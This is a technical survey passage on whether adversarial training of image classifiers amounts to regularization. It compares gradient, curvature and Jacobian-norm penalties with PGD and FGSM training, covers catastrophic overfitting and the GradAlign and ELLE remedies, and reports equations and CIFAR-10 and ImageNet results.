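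The usual robust objective is at most the clean loss plus $\varepsilon\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$, which suggests that adversarial training might keep the kernel norm small. Bietti and colleagues tracked two bounds in CIFAR-10 networks, an attack-based lower bound estimated on 1,000 training images and an upper bound given by the product of spectral norms. As they strengthened PGD training, the lower bound fell but the product rose. The two did not diverge this way in networks trained with separate penalties on output changes or gradients. Bietti and colleagues suggest that separating whole balls around the training images may take a more complex function than separating the images themselves, so the network becomes stable near the data while its global norm grows. Their results show that adversarial training can work without reducing the product of spectral norms, a common substitute for the kernel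 norm and the Lipschitz constant. Because the product is a loose bound, its rise doesn't prove that either of them increased.

When Bietti and colleagues constrained only the spectral norms of the layers, which limits the global Lipschitz constant, CIFAR-10 networks did not become robust, but adding the constraint to PGD training improved on PGD training alone. The two methods also had different effects on clean performance on small datasets. On protein classification tasks with about 100 sequences each, the average score was 0.432 with weight decay, 0.488 with PGD training, 0.583 with the spectral constraint and 0.615 with PGD training and the constraint together. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with standard augmentation, an 11-layer network reached 51.3% accuracy with PGD training, 54.1% with the constraint and 54.2% with both, so there the constraint accounted for nearly all of the gain.

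## Input-gradient penalties and small perturbations

Unlike weight norms and Lipschitz constants, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input depends on where the data lie, because it is computed at each training example. When the loss is smooth and the allowed perturbations are small enough, the average size of this gradient nearly determines how much adversarial perturbations increase the average loss. This is the usual argument for calling adversarial training a form of regularization.

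### The first-order expansion

Fix a network and an example, and write $\ell(x)$ for the loss as a function of the input and $g=\nabla\ell(x)$ for its gradient. Taylor's theorem gives

$$\ell(x+\delta)\;=\;\ell(x)+g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta ,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, at some point between $x$ and $x+\delta$. Among perturbations with $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$, the largest value of $g\cdot\delta$ is $\varepsilon\|g\|_*$, by the definition of the dual norm. Suppose the last term never exceeds $C\varepsilon^2/2$ in size. The attacker can then raise the loss by at most $\varepsilon\|g\|_*+C\varepsilon^2/2$. The perturbation that maximizes $g\cdot\delta$ already raises it by at least $\varepsilon\|g\|_*-C\varepsilon^2/2$. Averaging over the training set gives

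$$\text{robust loss}\;=\;\text{clean loss}\;+\;\varepsilon\,\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla\ell(x_i)\|_*\;+\;O(\varepsilon^2).$$

For the linear classifier with $w=(3,-4)$, an example with margin 2 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 has a first-order term of 0.083 and a true excess of 0.114. At a budget of 0.01 they are 0.0083 and 0.0086, so the error is more than a hundred times smaller.

Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack the dual norm is $\ell_1$, so the penalty is the sum of the absolute derivatives of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, contrast this with random noise, whose effects on different pixels mostly cancel. If all 3,072 derivatives for a CIFAR-10 image have the same size, an attacker who moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction changes the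 loss by about 55 times as much as random moves of the same size typically do. Training with random noise corresponds to a different penalty, Tikhonov regularization.

Gradient penalties are older than adversarial training. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed one in 1991 to improve generalization. Their method, double backpropagation, uses one backward pass to compute the gradient with respect to the input and another to compute how the size of that gradient depends on the weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, to first order, double backpropagation matches training on an equal mix of clean and $\ell_2$-attacked inputs. The penalty's coefficient is $\varepsilon/2$ instead of $\varepsilon$ because only half of the loss comes from attacked inputs.

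### A theorem about objective values

García Trillos and García Trillos (2021), in *On the Regularized Risk of Distributionally Robust Learning over Deep Neural Networks*, turn the expansion into a theorem that covers a range of attackers. Their attacker moves the data distribution by at most $\varepsilon$ in $p$-Wasserstein distance, which limits the average $p$-th power of the distance that examples move. At $p=\infty$, no example may move farther than $\varepsilon$, as in ordinary adversarial training. For $p$ between 2 and $\infty$, Theorem 1.9 states that the worst-case loss equals

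$$\text{clean loss}\;+\;\varepsilon\,\Big(\mathbb E\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}\;+\;O(\varepsilon^2),\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

Ordinary adversarial training has $q=1$, so the penalty is the average gradient norm. At $p=2$, the penalty is the root mean square of the gradient norms. If half the examples have gradient norm 0 and the other half have 2, the average is 1 and the root mean square is 1.41. The attacker with $p=2$ does more damage because it can concentrate its perturbation budget on the examples where the loss is steepest.

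The theorem requires the loss to be twice differentiable in the input, with second derivatives bounded by a single constant $C$ across all inputs and weights. García Trillos and García Trillos prove it for an idealized residual network with infinitely many layers, but they note that it holds for any model satisfying this condition. The condition is demanding. If the loss is a smooth function of $wx$, its second derivative in $x$ grows with $w^2$, so a single $C$ exists only if something limits the weights. Without one, training could move toward weights for which the neglected terms are large.

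The theorem implies that the two objectives differ by at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$ at every setting of the weights, and so do their minimum values. Weights that minimize one objective therefore come within order $\varepsilon^2$ of the minimum of the other, but the two sets of best weights need not be close to each other. Suppose two very different networks have robust losses of 0.500 and 0.501, and penalized losses of 0.501 and 0.500, respectively. The objectives differ by only 0.001 on each network, but the first network has the lower robust loss and the second has the lower penalized loss. On the scale of equivalences, the objectives agree to leading order in $\varepsilon$ but need not have the same minimizers.

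García Trillos and García Trillos recall that for generalized linear models, some distributional attacks lead exactly to lasso-type objectives. But they write that there is "no direct equivalence" between the adversarial problem and regularization in more general settings, including theirs.

### When the gradient is zero

The first-order term can miss a large increase in loss, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let $\ell(x)=1-\cos(20x)$, with a training example at $x=0$ and a perturbation budget of 0.1. The gradient is $20\sin(20x)$, so at the example the gradient and the penalty are both zero. But the attacker can move the input to 0.1, where the loss is $1-\cos 2\approx1.42$. The second derivative at the example is 400, which gives a second-order estimate of $\tfrac12\cdot400\cdot0.1^2=2$. This is too high because the second derivative shrinks as the input moves away from 0. At a budget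 of 0.01, the estimate is 0.02, very close to the true value of 0.0199.

The example is consistent with the theorem, since with $C=400$ the allowed error at $\varepsilon=0.1$ is also 2. But for any budget $\varepsilon$, the loss $1-\cos(\pi x/\varepsilon)$ has zero gradient at $x=0$ and a worst case of 2. If a model can represent all these functions, no single $C$ works for all of them. Minimizing the clean loss plus a gradient penalty would not rule them out either, because both terms are already zero at the training example.

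Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, give a sufficient condition for robustness that includes the missing part. Take a loss for which any value below $\ell_0$ guarantees a correct classification. Let $\omega(\varepsilon)$ be the most by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation when an input moves by up to $\varepsilon$. No smaller perturbation can then cause an error at $x$ if

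$$\ell(x)+\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*+\omega(\varepsilon)\;\le\;\ell_0 .$$

Ordinary training lowers the first term and a gradient penalty lowers the second. At the training point in the cosine example, the whole increase of 1.42 is linearization error, which neither ordinary training nor a gradient penalty controls.

### Curvature penalties

The obvious extension is to also penalize the next term of the expansion. García Trillos and García Trillos derive two versions for Euclidean attacks. When gradients are large compared with the budget, the attacker moves roughly along the gradient, and the extra term is $\varepsilon^2/2$ times the curvature in that direction. When gradients are very small, the attacker does better by moving in the direction of greatest upward curvature, and the extra term is $\varepsilon^2/2$ times the largest positive eigenvalue of the Hessian. The cosine example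 falls under the second case, and this formula gives the estimate of 2.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out how curvature affects the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Let $c$ be the increase in loss that causes a misclassification and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. If the loss is exactly quadratic near $x$, the smallest successful perturbation $r^*$ satisfies

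$$\|r^*\|_2\;\ge\;\frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}}-1\right),$$

with equality when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. Take $\|g\|_2=c=1$ and assume equality. The distance is close to 1 when the curvature is negligible, 0.5 when $\nu=4$ and 0.25 when $\nu=24$. Two examples with the same loss and the same gradient can therefore differ fourfold in robustness.

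Adversarial training reduces curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a normally trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on adversarial examples, which made the eigenvalues of the input Hessian much smaller. They also attacked both versions with perturbations of up to 4/255. The original network's accuracy was 38.0% after a single gradient step and 0.2% after 20 steps of PGD. The fine-tuned network's accuracy was 61.0% after the single step and 56.9% after PGD, so one gradient computed at the clean image was almost enough to match the strongest attack they found. Adversarial training thus makes the linear approximation more accurate.

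Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks directly for low curvature to test whether it causes the robustness. Their penalty, CURE, is $\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\|_2^2$, where $z$ is a unit vector along the signs of the gradient. It measures how much the gradient changes over a short step of length $h$. They chose this direction because the loss tends to curve sharply along it. The average cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 in the original network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning. CURE does not penalize the size of the gradient itself, and it penalizes downward curvature as well as upward, though only upward curvature helps an attacker.

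Twenty epochs of fine-tuning with CURE raised accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from zero to 36.3% for a ResNet-18 and to 41.4% for a larger WideResNet. Adversarial training reached 43.7% and 45.8%. A gradient-free attack and 100-step PGD revealed little hidden weakness in the WideResNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the results comparable and suggest that the remaining gap of four to seven points may be due to higher-order effects that a second-order penalty misses and to poorly tuned settings. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, but it shows that a penalty built from a local approximation can account for most of the robustness at a standard budget.

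Curvature penalties take less compute than multi-step attacks in this setup, with two backward passes per update instead of roughly ten, but they are still slower than ordinary training. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, which studies the stability of explanations instead of classifications, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) put the slowdown at about fourfold.

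### Early comparisons of gradient penalties with adversarial training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the first-order correspondence. They trained many copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using gradient penalties, single-step attacks or PGD, each at a range of strengths. They attacked the trained networks with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255. At each value of $\varepsilon$, networks trained with a gradient penalty had almost the same gradient norms, clean accuracy and vulnerability as those trained on the matching single-step attack. PGD training gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. Across the methods, the average gradient norm nearly determined how vulnerable a network was.

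The choice between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ penalties hardly affected the trade-offs either, because the two norms were almost proportional to each other in these networks. Gradient norms were much larger on test images than on training images, so flattening the loss at the training data doesn't flatten it equally elsewhere.

These tests used perturbation budgets several times smaller than the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. In 2019, Finlay and Oberman described the wider experimental evidence as "mixed" and noted that gradient penalties were not yet competitive with multi-step adversarial training. They tried to improve the method in two ways.

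They penalized the squared dual norm, which corresponds to a different attacker. This attacker has no fixed budget, but $\|\delta\|^2/(2\tau)$ is subtracted from the loss increase it gets from a perturbation $\delta$. If the loss is linear, the best attack has size $\tau\|g\|_*$ and yields a net gain of $\tau\|g\|_*^2/2$, so examples with larger gradients receive larger perturbations. For a smooth loss with curvature at most $C<1/\tau$, the penalized objective is an upper bound on this attacker's worst case if the coefficient is increased from $\tau$ to $\tau/(1-\tau C)$.

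They also replaced double backpropagation with a finite difference, taking a short step of length $h$ along the gradient and dividing the change in loss by $h$. This was roughly 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. It also penalizes some of the linearization error, since the measured change includes any curvature along the step.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNeXt network under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. They ran four attacks, including a gradient-free one, on each of 1,000 images and kept the most successful attack for each image.

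| Training | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% | 2.1 |
| PGD, ε = 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% | 10.8 |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% | 12.1 |
| Squared gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% | 5.2 |

The penalty came within two points of the best PGD-trained network at 2/255 and took half the time, but it was almost 13 points behind at 8/255. Finlay and Oberman call it competitive with adversarial training, which is fair only for the smaller perturbation. On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, an $\ell_2$ version of the penalty lowered top-5 error at 2/255 from 90.2% to 52.8%, but at 8/255 the error was still 95.9%. They did not have the computing resources to train an ImageNet network with multi-step PGD for comparison.

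### A controlled test on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, compared adversarial training with a gradient penalty on Swin-B, a vision transformer. Both methods started from the same kind of pretrained network and used the same training recipe. One network trained on three-step PGD attacks with a budget of 4/255, while the other trained only on unattacked images, with a penalty on the $\ell_1$ norm of the loss's input gradient. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, one of which uses no gradients.

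| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| PGD, three steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gap between the penalty and PGD training shrinks from 4.5 points at 4/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 0.4 at 1/255, as the first-order expansion predicts. But this is imperfect evidence, because the PGD network was trained at 4/255 throughout. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that training it at a smaller budget might have widened the gaps at 2/255 and 1/255. The gap grew at larger budgets but stayed below ten points up to 32/255 under a 100-step PGD attack.

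Training with the penalty was also faster, at 1.85 seconds per batch against 2.94 for PGD training. Uninformative gradients can make a network seem more robust than it is, but several checks for this, such as doubling the number of attack steps, barely changed the result.

The penalized objective in this experiment differs slightly from the one in the theorem. The expansion gives equal weight to the clean loss and $\varepsilon$ times the gradient norm, whereas Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used weights of 0.8 and 1.2. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 1.4 raised robust accuracy to 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. The experiment therefore compares two well-tuned training methods, and their similar accuracy is a practical finding that the theorem alone would not guarantee.

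Measurements of the loss around the images help explain the remaining gap. At clean images, the two robust networks had almost the same gradient and curvature. The average $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient was 0.31 for both, and the average spectral norm of the Hessian was 0.79 with the gradient penalty and 0.75 with PGD training. For the ordinary network, these figures were 28.7 and about a million. But when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved step by step from a clean image toward an attacked one, curvature rose much faster in the penalized network than in the PGD-trained one, and the gradient and the loss ended up higher. The penalized network's average linearity error within the perturbation budget was also more than twice as large. The gradient penalty acts only at the clean image, while PGD training constrains the loss at the attacked one.

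The networks also differed in their gradients on the clean images they misclassified. The PGD-trained network's gradients were nearly always large on these images, whereas a penalized network's were often small. So two networks can have similar accuracy and similar average gradients without computing similar functions.

### Smooth activations and ReLU

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that earlier gradient penalties had done poorly because of rectified linear units (ReLUs), whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Swin transformers use GELU, a smooth function of similar shape. To isolate the activation function's effect, they took a pretrained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs with GELU or SiLU, another smooth function, and fine-tuned each version briefly. They then trained every version with both methods and tested it with AutoAttack at 4/255.

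| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | PGD: clean | PGD: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Changing from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by about 23 points with the gradient penalty and by only one point with PGD training.

This result may reflect the theorem's smoothness condition, which ReLU networks violate, though that is an interpretation and the numbers only partly fit it. A ReLU network has kinks where second derivatives don't exist, so no constant $C$ limits them. For instance, a loss of $\max(0,x-0.05)$ has zero gradient at $x=0$ but still rises within a budget of 0.1. If the penalty had simply stopped approximating the excess, the network would probably have had small gradients, good clean accuracy and poor robustness. Instead, clean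 accuracy collapsed to 17%, which suggests that training could not minimize the penalized objective.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues offer an explanation of this sort, that gradient descent is not guaranteed to work on a penalty whose own gradient is not well behaved. For example, a single ReLU unit $a\max(wx+b,0)$ has slope $aw$ in $x$ when it is active and 0 otherwise. A small change in $b$ leaves this slope unchanged at almost every input, so gradient descent on the slope gets no signal about where to put the kink. With GELU, the slope varies smoothly with $b$. Even the smooth networks trained at the required penalty strength only when the optimizer adapted its step sizes and started with a low learning rate, so earlier studies may have had more than one optimization problem.

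ReLU networks can be trained with gradient penalties. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did so, as did Finlay and Oberman, and their networks didn't collapse. Away from its kinks, a ReLU network's output is exactly linear in the input, and the operator-norm theorem of Roth and colleagues also depends on this property. The question is how far an attacker can move the input before it enters a region where the network follows a different linear map.

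An experiment on MNIST shows how large perturbations can get, for one network, before a penalty based on a local approximation falls behind adversarial training. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) build a penalty for ReLU networks without differentiating with respect to the input. During the forward pass, they record how each layer's ReLUs change its signal, carry those changes through the remaining layers as if these were linear, and penalize any resulting shift in the prediction. The penalty matched 40-step PGD training up to a perturbation budget of 1.2% of the image's $\ell_2$ norm and three-step training up to 2%, then fell behind both. Johnson and Rim attribute the decline to perturbations that leave the region where their expansion describes the network. These budgets are very small, since even an undefended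 network kept 88.4% accuracy at 7.5%.

In adversarial training, making activation functions smoother can reduce robustness. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using activation functions with an adjustable maximum second derivative. As this value grows, the functions approach ReLU. For three training methods, robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 peaked when the value was between 4 and 10, though each setting was run only once. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline at higher values to the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, not the inputs, and the decline at lower values to a loss of expressive power. Smooth activations can therefore affect robustness in ways unrelated to the accuracy of the first-order expansion.

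## Jacobian-norm penalties and multi-step attacks

The Jacobian measures how sensitive each of a network's outputs is to the input, whereas the gradient of the loss measures only the sensitivity of the loss. Roth and colleagues use the Jacobian to analyse multi-step attacks. They prove that adversarial training is equivalent to regularization, but only for a particular attack loss and for perturbations small enough that the network behaves as a linear function. Their paper is often cited as proof of the broader claim that adversarial training of deep networks is regularization.

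### An attack step as a pass through the Jacobian

Here $f(x)$ denotes the network's logits, the raw class scores before they become probabilities, and $J$ is their Jacobian at $x$. A small perturbation $\delta$ of $x$ changes the logits by about $J\delta$. The spectral norm of $J$, its largest singular value, is the largest factor by which $J$ can lengthen a vector.

The power method finds this number by repeated multiplication. It starts from an output direction $u$, computes $J^\top u$, and rescales the result to length 1 to get an input direction $v$. Then it computes $Jv$, uses the result as the new $u$, and repeats. In a neural network, multiplying by $J^\top$ is a backward pass and multiplying by $J$ is a forward pass.

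Suppose $J$ has singular values 3 and 1, and choose coordinates so that it triples the first component of a vector and leaves the second unchanged. Let the first output direction be $u=(0.6,\,0.8)$, which has more weight on the component with the smaller singular value. The backward pass gives $(1.8,\,0.8)$, or $v=(0.914,\,0.406)$ after rescaling. The forward pass turns this into $(2.74,\,0.41)$, whose length is the gain, so one step already achieves 2.77 out of a possible 3. The second step gives $v=(0.999,\,0.049)$ and a gain of 3.00. Each further step divides the ratio of the second component to the first by nine.

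A PGD step has the same parts. The forward pass computes the logits at the current perturbed input, the attacker's loss sets the direction to push them, and the backward pass converts this into a direction for the input. If the attacker's loss is the distance between the clean and perturbed logits, the attack pushes the logits further in the direction they have already moved. For a linear function that direction is $Jv$, and the attack is the power method.

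The same argument works for other norms. The operator norm $\|J\|_{p,q}$ is the largest change in the logits, measured in the $\ell_q$ norm, that an input change of $\ell_p$ size 1 can cause. The spectral norm is the case $p=q=2$. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the rescaling step replaces each component of the input direction with its sign.

### The theorem and its conditions

Theorem 1 of Roth and colleagues has four conditions:

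- The network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. Each pattern of active and inactive units then defines a region of inputs on which the network is exactly linear, apart from a constant offset.
- The perturbation budget is so small that the whole ball of allowed perturbations around the input lies inside one such region.
- The step size of the attack is infinite, so each step discards the previous perturbation and lands on the edge of the ball.
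- The attacker maximizes $\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_q$ over perturbations with $\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$, where $p$ and $q$ are each 1, 2 or $\infty$.

Under these conditions, PGD training is equivalent to penalizing the operator norm of the Jacobian by the power method:

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_q\;=\;\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\varepsilon\,\|J\|_{p,q}.$$

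The equation needs only the first two conditions and the choice of loss. Inside the region, $f(x+\delta)-f(x)$ equals $J\delta$, and the largest size of $J\delta$ over the ball is $\varepsilon\|J\|_{p,q}$ by definition. The infinite step size makes the two algorithms compute the same perturbation at every step. Finding the maximum is NP-hard for some pairs of norms, including an $\ell_\infty$ attack with an $\ell_2$ distance between logits, so both searches may stop short of it. With an infinite step size, they still stop at the same point if they start from the same one. This condition is probably the mildest in practice. When Roth and colleagues increased the step size in ordinary adversarial training, robustness rose at first and then levelled off, even at very large values.

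This is equality of objectives on the scale of equivalences, but only for weights at which the ball around each training input lies entirely within one region. Training moves the boundaries between regions, so the equality can fail after a weight update even if it held before.

Also, the left side of the equation has the form of TRADES, with a norm in place of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, rather than that of the min-max objective. So the theorem starts from an objective that already has a separate penalty, and it adds a description of that penalty as a property of the network at the clean input.

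### Cross-entropy and region boundaries

In most adversarial training, the attack increases the cross-entropy loss for the correct label. Roth and colleagues show in their appendix that the gradient of this loss with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The forward pass returns this gradient instead of $Jv$, while the backward pass is unchanged, so the attack only resembles a power method.

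With two classes, if the correct class has probability $p$, the push is $(p-1,\,1-p)$, which always points along $(-1,\,1)$. Inside a linear region, every step therefore has the same input direction, and a single full-size step finds the worst perturbation. The robust loss follows the earlier formula for linear classifiers, with $J^\top(1,-1)$ as the weight vector, and need not depend on the largest singular value of $J$.

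The two penalties can target different directions. For example, if one input direction raises both logits equally with a gain of 3, and a perpendicular direction drives them apart with a gain of 1, the spectral norm is 3. Adding the same amount to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a cross-entropy attack gains nothing from the first direction, but a spectral-norm penalty mainly suppresses it. With more than two classes, the direction in which the attack pushes the logits can change as the probabilities change, and later steps can improve on the first, but no cross-entropy attack gains from a shift common to all logits.

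The other gap appears when the ball crosses a boundary between regions. Take $f(x)=x+4\max(x-0.05,\,0)$ at $x=0$, where the slope is 1. For a budget of 0.05, the largest change in output is 0.05, which matches the Jacobian's linear estimate. For a budget of 0.1, the linear estimate is 0.1, but the largest change is 0.3. Roth and colleagues leave open the extension of their theorem to this case, which they call highly nontrivial because the effect of a crossing depends on which units are active and on the precise weights. They argue that the correspondence holds approximately as long as the Jacobian stays nearly constant across the ball.

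### Experiments on CIFAR-10

Roth and colleagues tested this approximate claim on a seven-layer convolutional network and a much larger one, WRN-28-10. They compared adversarial training with a data-dependent penalty on the Jacobian at each training image and a global penalty on the spectral norms of the weight matrices. They chose the smallest attack budgets that fooled the ordinary network on almost every image, and tuned the penalties until clean accuracy roughly matched that of adversarial training.

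| Training | Clean accuracy, 7-layer network | Clean accuracy, WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, ε = 1.75 | 83.6% | 91.8% |
| Data-dependent spectral norm | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 82.9% | – |
| Data-dependent operator norm, ℓ∞ | 83.0% | – |
| Global spectral norm | 81.5% | – |

Matching clean accuracy is sensible because a stronger penalty could otherwise improve robustness while lowering accuracy. As the attack grew stronger, the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained networks and of those with the data-dependent penalty fell along nearly the same curve. The global penalty gave little protection, although it lowered clean accuracy slightly more. It also left the singular values of the Jacobian close to those from ordinary training, while the other two methods reduced them considerably. Updating the global penalty's estimates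 ten times per training step instead of once made no difference.

These experiments go beyond what the theorem covers, because the attacks used cross-entropy and ten steps of finite size. But the penalty may have used perturbed images as well as clean ones. Roth and colleagues describe two versions. One uses the singular value of the Jacobian at the clean image. The other finds the dominant input direction $v$ at the clean image and penalizes $\|f(x+\varepsilon v)-f(x)\|_2^2$, the change in the logits after a step of size $\varepsilon$. They found the second slightly more stable, and their listed settings include a value of $\varepsilon$, which only the second needs. If the curves come from the second version, the "regularized" networks were also trained on the outputs at perturbed images, which makes their similarity to adversarially trained networks less surprising. The penalty also takes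 as much computation as PGD training with the same number of steps.

The robustness curves come from ten-step gradient attacks. Roth and colleagues report that their conclusions held with more steps. But extra steps don't always reveal uninformative gradients, so an evaluation such as AutoAttack would strengthen the comparison.

### Does near-linearity support the theorem?

The main evidence for extending the theorem to realistic budgets comes from Roth and colleagues, who perturbed test images by increasing amounts and measured how far the last hidden layer departed from its linear approximation at the clean image. For adversarially trained networks and those trained with the data-dependent penalty, the departure stayed small up to about the training budget, even in adversarial directions, while for ordinary networks it was much larger. The first two kinds of network also had larger linear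 regions than ordinary networks around test images, but not around random points far from the data.

So the theorem's description is roughly accurate for the networks after training, but not before it. The penalized networks started from a pretrained checkpoint, and ordinary training leaves a network far from linear at these budgets. During at least the early part of training, no theorem guaranteed that the two objectives would agree. The methods being compared partly produced the near-linearity at the end. That near-linearity explains why the finished networks' adversarial excess is similar to their Jacobian norms, but not how training made the networks nearly linear.

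In the ImageNet comparison by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, PGD training left the loss closer to linear than a gradient penalty did, probably because a multi-step attack can follow the loss as it curves. Single-step training is a useful test of how much depends on linearity because a single-step attack cannot do this.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The standard single-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel value by $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the loss's derivative with respect to that pixel. It finds the exact worst case if the gradient is constant throughout the allowed region. FGSM training takes far less compute than PGD training and often works well at first, but the network can then lose all its robustness to multi-step attacks within a single epoch while still resisting FGSM. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting,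 is distinct from robust overfitting, a gradual decline in robustness on test data that also affects multi-step training.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked a ResNet-18 through catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=8/255$. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They measured local linearity by gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the loss gradients at an image and at a random point within the perturbation budget. Gradient alignment is 1 for a linear loss, and it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05.

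Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%. This casts some doubt on Roth and colleagues' claim that single-step training fails because one round of the power method approximates the dominant singular vector poorly. One step was nearly enough while the loss stayed close to linear. Training failed when the loss stopped being close to linear, and by then the theorem no longer applied.

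The failure doesn't require a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies pixel-level noise, so a tiny perturbation switched many ReLUs on or off. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the failure in deep networks.

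An earlier remedy was to start FGSM from a random point in the allowed region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this postponed the collapse on CIFAR-10 but still gave 0% robust accuracy at a budget of 10/255. They also showed that a random start helps because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average, which improves the linear approximation, and not because of the randomness itself. At a budget of 8/255 and with early stopping, plain FGSM with its step shortened to 7/255 reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% with the random start.

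### GradAlign and ELLE

If the collapse is a loss of local linearity, a penalty on nonlinearity should prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which adds to the FGSM training loss the term

$$\lambda\;\mathbb E_{\eta}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla\ell(x),\,\nabla\ell(x+\eta)\big)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is uniform random noise within the budget. The cosine ignores the size of the gradients, so a steep but linear loss incurs no penalty. GradAlign therefore can't replace adversarial training in the way that a first-order gradient penalty is meant to. Its purpose is to keep the single-step attack accurate, and the attack supplies the pressure toward robustness.

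The table shows their CIFAR-10 results without early stopping. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts and the same perturbation budget as in training.

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
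| PGD, two steps | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| PGD, two steps + GradAlign | 81.2% | 47.8% | 61.4% | 29.8% |
| PGD, ten steps | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

The two-step rows show most clearly when GradAlign helps. At 8/255, two-step training doesn't collapse and GradAlign brings no benefit. At 16/255, it collapses in some runs, and GradAlign triples its average robust accuracy. So the penalty helps only when the network is at risk of losing its local linearity. Under AutoAttack, the robust accuracy of FGSM with GradAlign fell to 44.5% at 8/255 and 20.6% at 16/255, but that of FGSM with a random start fell by a similar amount at 8/255, to 42.8%. The ImageNet results are less clear. Plain FGSM never collapsed at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, and at 6/255 only the version with the random start did.

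GradAlign needs double backpropagation, which made FGSM training about three times slower. A cheaper alternative is Efficient Local Linearity Enforcement (ELLE), which Abad Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024. As *SORA* (2026), a paper on single-step attacks, describes it, ELLE draws two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ within the budget, picks a random point $x_c=(1-\alpha)x_a+\alpha x_b$ between them, and penalizes

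$$\Big|\,\ell(x_c)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(x_a)-\alpha\,\ell(x_b)\,\Big|^2 .$$

This is zero when the loss is linear. If the loss has constant curvature $c$ along a segment of length $d$, the quantity inside the bars has size $\tfrac12 c\,\alpha(1-\alpha)d^2$. ELLE therefore penalizes curvature, using three forward passes and no second derivatives.

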